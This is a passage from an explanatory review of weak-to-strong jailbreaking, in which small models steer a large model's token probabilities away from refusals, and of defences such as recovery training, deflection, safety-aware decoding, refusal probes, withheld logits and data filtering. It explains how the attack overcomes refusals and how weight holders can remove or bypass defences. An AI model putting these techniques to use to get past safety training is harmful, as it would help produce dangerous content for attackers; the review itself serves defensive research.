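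But a harmful opening alone seems to achieve much less than the full attack. Zhao and colleagues put the first few tokens of an unsafe model's answer in the prompt and told the target to continue. Llama 2 70B complied with 3.4% of AdvBench requests, against 99.2% under the full attack. Words in a prompt probably have less effect than words fixed in the answer itself. Still, even with fixed openings, the success rate Qi and colleagues measured for the 7B chat model levelled off at 57%, on different requests and with a stricter judge. Across six recent models in Struppek and colleagues' study, opening with a general phrase of agreement worked only about 20% of the time.

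Unlike prefilling, the attack steers the target model at every token. If the target starts to refuse halfway through an answer, the small models can steer it back to answering if their predictions differ enough at that point.

Suppose a deeply aligned target has a 90% chance of returning to a refusal in the middle of a harmful answer. If the small models are only shallowly aligned, the guide and the reference might each have a 5% chance of doing so. The ratio of their probabilities is then one, so the steering has no effect and the target will probably refuse. But if the developer trained the reference, which is the small safe model, in the same way as the target, the reference also has a 90% chance of returning to a refusal. With the guide still at 5%, steering at strength one cuts the target's chance of refusing from 90% to 5%.

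Deeper alignment would therefore help most when the attacker's small models lack it. When the reference model has it too, the guide's influence no longer fades, because the two small models' predictions keep differing wherever the reference would refuse. Neither Qi and colleagues nor Lyu and colleagues report testing their more deeply trained models against weak-to-strong jailbreaking.

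## Which defences have been tried, and whom do they protect?

A developer can train a defence into a model's parameters, so that every copy includes it, even the ones people download. A developer can also add a defence to the program that runs the model, but that protects only the copies the operator serves. Someone who has downloaded the parameters controls decoding and can run the model with a different program that omits the defence.

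Zhao and colleagues tested one defence against weak-to-strong jailbreaking. Other researchers tested their defences against different attacks, so those results are only indirect evidence of how well the defences would work against weak-to-strong jailbreaking.

### Making harmful answers less likely

Zhao and colleagues tried gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by lowering the probability of each token in an example answer. They ran 100 steps on the chat version of Llama 2 13B, using 200 harmful requests with harmful answers. The model's other abilities barely declined. Its accuracy on school-level arithmetic problems, for example, fell from 32.2% to 31.5%.

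The success rate of weak-to-strong jailbreaking fell by only 5 to 10 percentage points from about 99%, so the attack presumably still worked on around nine requests in ten. The success rate of attacks that vary the sampling settings fell by 20 to 40 points. In the paper's introduction, the researchers report a 20% reduction without naming the attack. That figure matches the low end for sampling attacks but is at least twice the reduction they measured for weak-to-strong jailbreaking.

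The equation may explain why the gain was small. Steering multiplies the target's odds of compliance, so a defence has to cut those odds by as large a factor to cancel the effect. In the invented example from the first section, the small models multiplied the odds by 361 and brought compliance to 88%. If training had first cut the target's odds tenfold, compliance would still have reached about 42%. Raising the strength factor from 1 to 1.4 would then bring it back to nearly 90%.

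A developer can't simply run gradient ascent for longer, because it can eventually damage the model's other abilities. Its updates grow as a token becomes less likely, whereas the updates in ordinary training shrink as the training succeeds, so gradient ascent has no natural stopping point.

### Training a model to recover

Qi and colleagues proposed safety recovery examples, in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. They used 256 harmful requests to train the chat version of Llama 2 7B. Half the time, the example was a plain refusal. Otherwise, the refusal followed 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, and the model learned to produce only the refusal. To keep the model useful, the researchers also trained it on ordinary requests paired with its own earlier answers.

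| Attack on Llama 2 7B | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automated search for a jailbreak prompt (AdvBench) | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varying the sampling settings (MaliciousInstruct) | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The training seemed to make the model only slightly less helpful. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model on everyday requests fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, found larger declines when they gave the same model this kind of training. Its score on school-level arithmetic fell from 15.9% to 11.6%, and it wrongly refused 29.6% of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests, up from 20.0%.

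The protection also weakens with longer harmful openings. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) made Gemma 2 9B's answers begin with the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer. A version trained on recovery examples refused to continue 47% to 61% of the time across four sets of requests. This is still unreliable, though the original model almost never refused.

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, extended the effect of training further into the answer without recovery examples. They applied direct preference optimization to pairs of safe and unsafe answers, sorted from easy to hard. A pair counted as easy if the untrained model's answer was much closer in meaning to the safe answer than to the unsafe one. They trained the model in three stages, gradually adding harder pairs within each stage.

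To see how far into an answer the effect reached, they compared the log-probability of each of the first 128 tokens in 200 unsafe answers before and after training. Between tokens 20 and 100, ordinary preference training lowered it by 3.3 on average, which typically made an unsafe token about 27 times less likely. The curriculum lowered it by 9.0, which made one about 8,000 times less likely.

Those factors overstate how safe the models became. Prefilling still succeeded 15% to 29% of the time across three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, compared with 34% to 60% after ordinary preference training. A model trained to make the exact words of one unsafe answer less likely can still give the same content in other words.

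### Giving a harmless answer instead of refusing

Steering at every token can suppress even a late refusal, so the defence in *Strategic Deflection* relies less on refusals. The researchers train the model to give a harmless answer on the same subject. Under attack, a model asked how to steal from a museum might agree to help and then describe how museums protect their collections.

The dataset built for this contains 3,400 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair open with the same words of agreement, but the preferred one continues harmlessly and the rejected one harmfully.

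The researchers tested the defence against an attack that gives the answer a fixed, agreeable opening and makes refusal words less likely throughout. Like weak-to-strong jailbreaking, this attack manipulates logits, but it uses a list of words instead of a pair of small models. The researchers did not test the defence against weak-to-strong jailbreaking. The table shows how often an AI judge found harmful content in answers to AdvBench requests.

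| Model under attack | No added defence | Recovery examples | Strategic deflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 92.6% | 59.4% | 34.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 89.3% | – | 8.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.7% | – | 13.1% |

Recovery examples did much worse here than against prefilling, as expected if the attack also suppresses late refusals. But the test may favour deflection, because the attack and the defence's training data both begin with words of agreement. The training method also made a large difference. The version in the table used a variant of direct preference optimization that also trains the model directly on the preferred answers. With standard direct preference optimization on the same pairs, the attack still succeeded 72.6% of the time against Llama 3.2 3B.

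The side effects were modest. Scores on four short tests of general ability changed little. Llama 3.2 3B openly refused 85.6% of direct harmful requests, down from 95.8%, but the judge found none of its answers harmful.

Like deeper alignment, deflection would probably help most against weak-to-strong jailbreaking when the attacker's reference model lacks it. Such a model might continue a harmless answer much as the guide would, and steering would then have little effect.

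### Can someone with the weights train these defences away?

Further training can undo the protection a model gains from recovery examples, even by accident. Zhang and colleagues gave the recovery-trained Gemma 2 9B just 50 more steps of training on harmless instructions. When its answers were made to start with 100 harmful tokens, its refusal rate fell from 90% before this training to 10% after it. Qi and colleagues found that their recovery-trained model held up better than the original in several tests, but deliberate training on harmful data could still make it unsafe.

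There is less direct evidence on the others. Kumar and colleagues did not try to undo the curriculum in their main experiments, but they started with versions of three open-weight models from which the developers' safety training had been removed after public release. These versions complied with 73% to 94% of harmful requests.

Neither the deflection experiments nor Zhao and colleagues' test of gradient ascent included an attempt to train the defence away. Deflection took just over three hours of training on a single processor for Llama 3.2 3B, and gradient ascent took 100 steps, so a similarly small amount of training might remove them.

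Qi and colleagues also made safety training harder to remove by limiting how far fine-tuning can change the first few tokens of an answer. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 88.9% of requests without the limit and 4.6% with it. This could protect a company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers, because the company chooses the training method. It would not stop someone who has the weights, because they could train without the limit.

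Even if a defence built into the target model's weights stopped weak-to-strong jailbreaking, an attacker could still fine-tune the model directly, and the cost of doing so is only a modest obstacle.

### Defences on the operator's servers

Wang and colleagues use a small model to steer a large one towards safety. They trained a 1.1B model on recovery examples and combined its probabilities with those of a larger model that had not had this training:

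combined(t) = large(t) + w × [small(t) − large(t)]

Here w is the weight on the small model. The attack multiplies by a ratio, but this formula takes a weighted average when w is between 0 and 1. An average can make a token likely even when the large model gives it a very low probability. For example, if the large model gives a refusal token a probability of 2% and the small model gives it 95%, a weight of 0.8 brings it to about 76% before rescaling.

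Giving a 1.1B model that much weight all the time would make the large model less capable, so the method adjusts the weight according to how well the two models agree. The small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all at once, which is a standard way to speed up decoding. If the combined model accepts most of the draft, the request is probably harmless and the small model's weight stays low. If it rejects many tokens, the program treats this as a sign of a jailbreak and raises the weight.

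With 20 harmful tokens fixed at the start of the answer, Llama 2 13B gave harmful answers 32.4% of the time without the defence and 5.5% with it. The drafting cut the average time per token by 29%. On Llama 2 7B, refusals of harmless requests rose only from 20.0% to 20.8%. The main drawback was in mathematics, where the 13B model's score fell from 32.3% to 26.5%.

Wang and colleagues tested no model larger than 13B. Zhao and colleagues' results with a 1.3B guide suggest that a small model can steer across a wider gap in size. The loss of ability might also grow with that gap.

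Any-Depth Alignment needs no second model. Chat software inserts a few special tokens to mark where the model's reply begins, and safety-trained models seem to decide at that point whether to refuse. Zhang and colleagues found that inserting the same tokens in the middle of a harmful answer often makes the model refuse to continue.

The defence has two versions. The "rethinking" version inserts the tokens at regular intervals in a separate copy of the answer and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the program stops the answer. The "probe" version applies a simple classifier to the model's internal state at the inserted tokens to predict whether the answer is harmful.

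With 500 harmful tokens already in place, the original Gemma 2 9B refused at most 1.3% of requests in each of four test sets. Rethinking raised this to between 79% and 94%, and the probe stopped at least 99.7%. The comparison slightly favours the probe, which only had to flag harmful text, while the original model had to write a recognisable refusal within 50 tokens. On eight sets of harmless requests, the probe wrongly flagged between 0% and 1.8%.

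Each probe check took about 25 milliseconds, while a separate safety model took nearly half a second to check a 10,000-token answer. Only operators with access to the model's internal state can use the probe, and some harmful text can reach the user between checks.

The signal the probe reads is much harder to train away than refusals. After 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning, the probe still caught over 99% of harmful answers with 100 tokens in place. After training on harmful data, it caught about 90% on Gemma 2. But someone who runs the model on their own hardware can delete the check without training anything. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend the method for models that an operator serves.

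The same limit applies to Wang and colleagues' method, because an attacker who controls decoding can leave out the safe small model.

These defences mainly protect hosted models from other attacks, such as jailbreak prompts and prefilling. When Zhang and colleagues prefilled 100 harmful tokens in Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model, its refusal rate fell below 25%. The rethinking defence restored it to over 95%, even with 500 tokens.

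### Withholding the probabilities

The operator of a closed model can also withhold its logits. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this could prevent their attack, but point to techniques for reconstructing hidden probabilities from what an interface reveals. They did not test whether the reconstructed probabilities would be good enough to steer a model.

Withholding logits takes no extra computation, but it deprives customers of token probabilities. Developers use these to estimate a model's confidence in an answer, for example, and researchers use them to study its behaviour.

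It also doesn't prevent every kind of steering, since weak-to-strong search can choose among passages that a closed model has already written. That would be of little use to an attacker if the model refuses consistently, because all the candidates would be refusals.

Developers of open-weight models don't have this option.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

The defences so far try to control a model's output and leave its knowledge largely intact. Developers can instead keep dangerous material out of the training data. Steering changes each token's probability, but it can't reliably produce information that none of the models has learned. However, a small model used for steering could supply some of the missing material if it had been trained on it.

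Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried a limited version of this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which cites Reuters, the company removed cybersecurity data from the model's training corpus and reinforcement learning tasks. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing weights that would extend the limits of hacking ability, a more modest goal than making the model unable to hack.

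The effect was partial. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

One likely reason is that the filtering came late. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model shares its base with the earlier Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. Filtering the later data can't remove what the base model already learned. Moonshot also wanted to preserve general programming skills, which overlap with those needed for hacking.

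Someone with the weights could try to train the missing ability back in. This should be harder than removing refusals from a model that already has the knowledge, because it requires suitable training data. Moonshot's scores don't show how much harder it would be.
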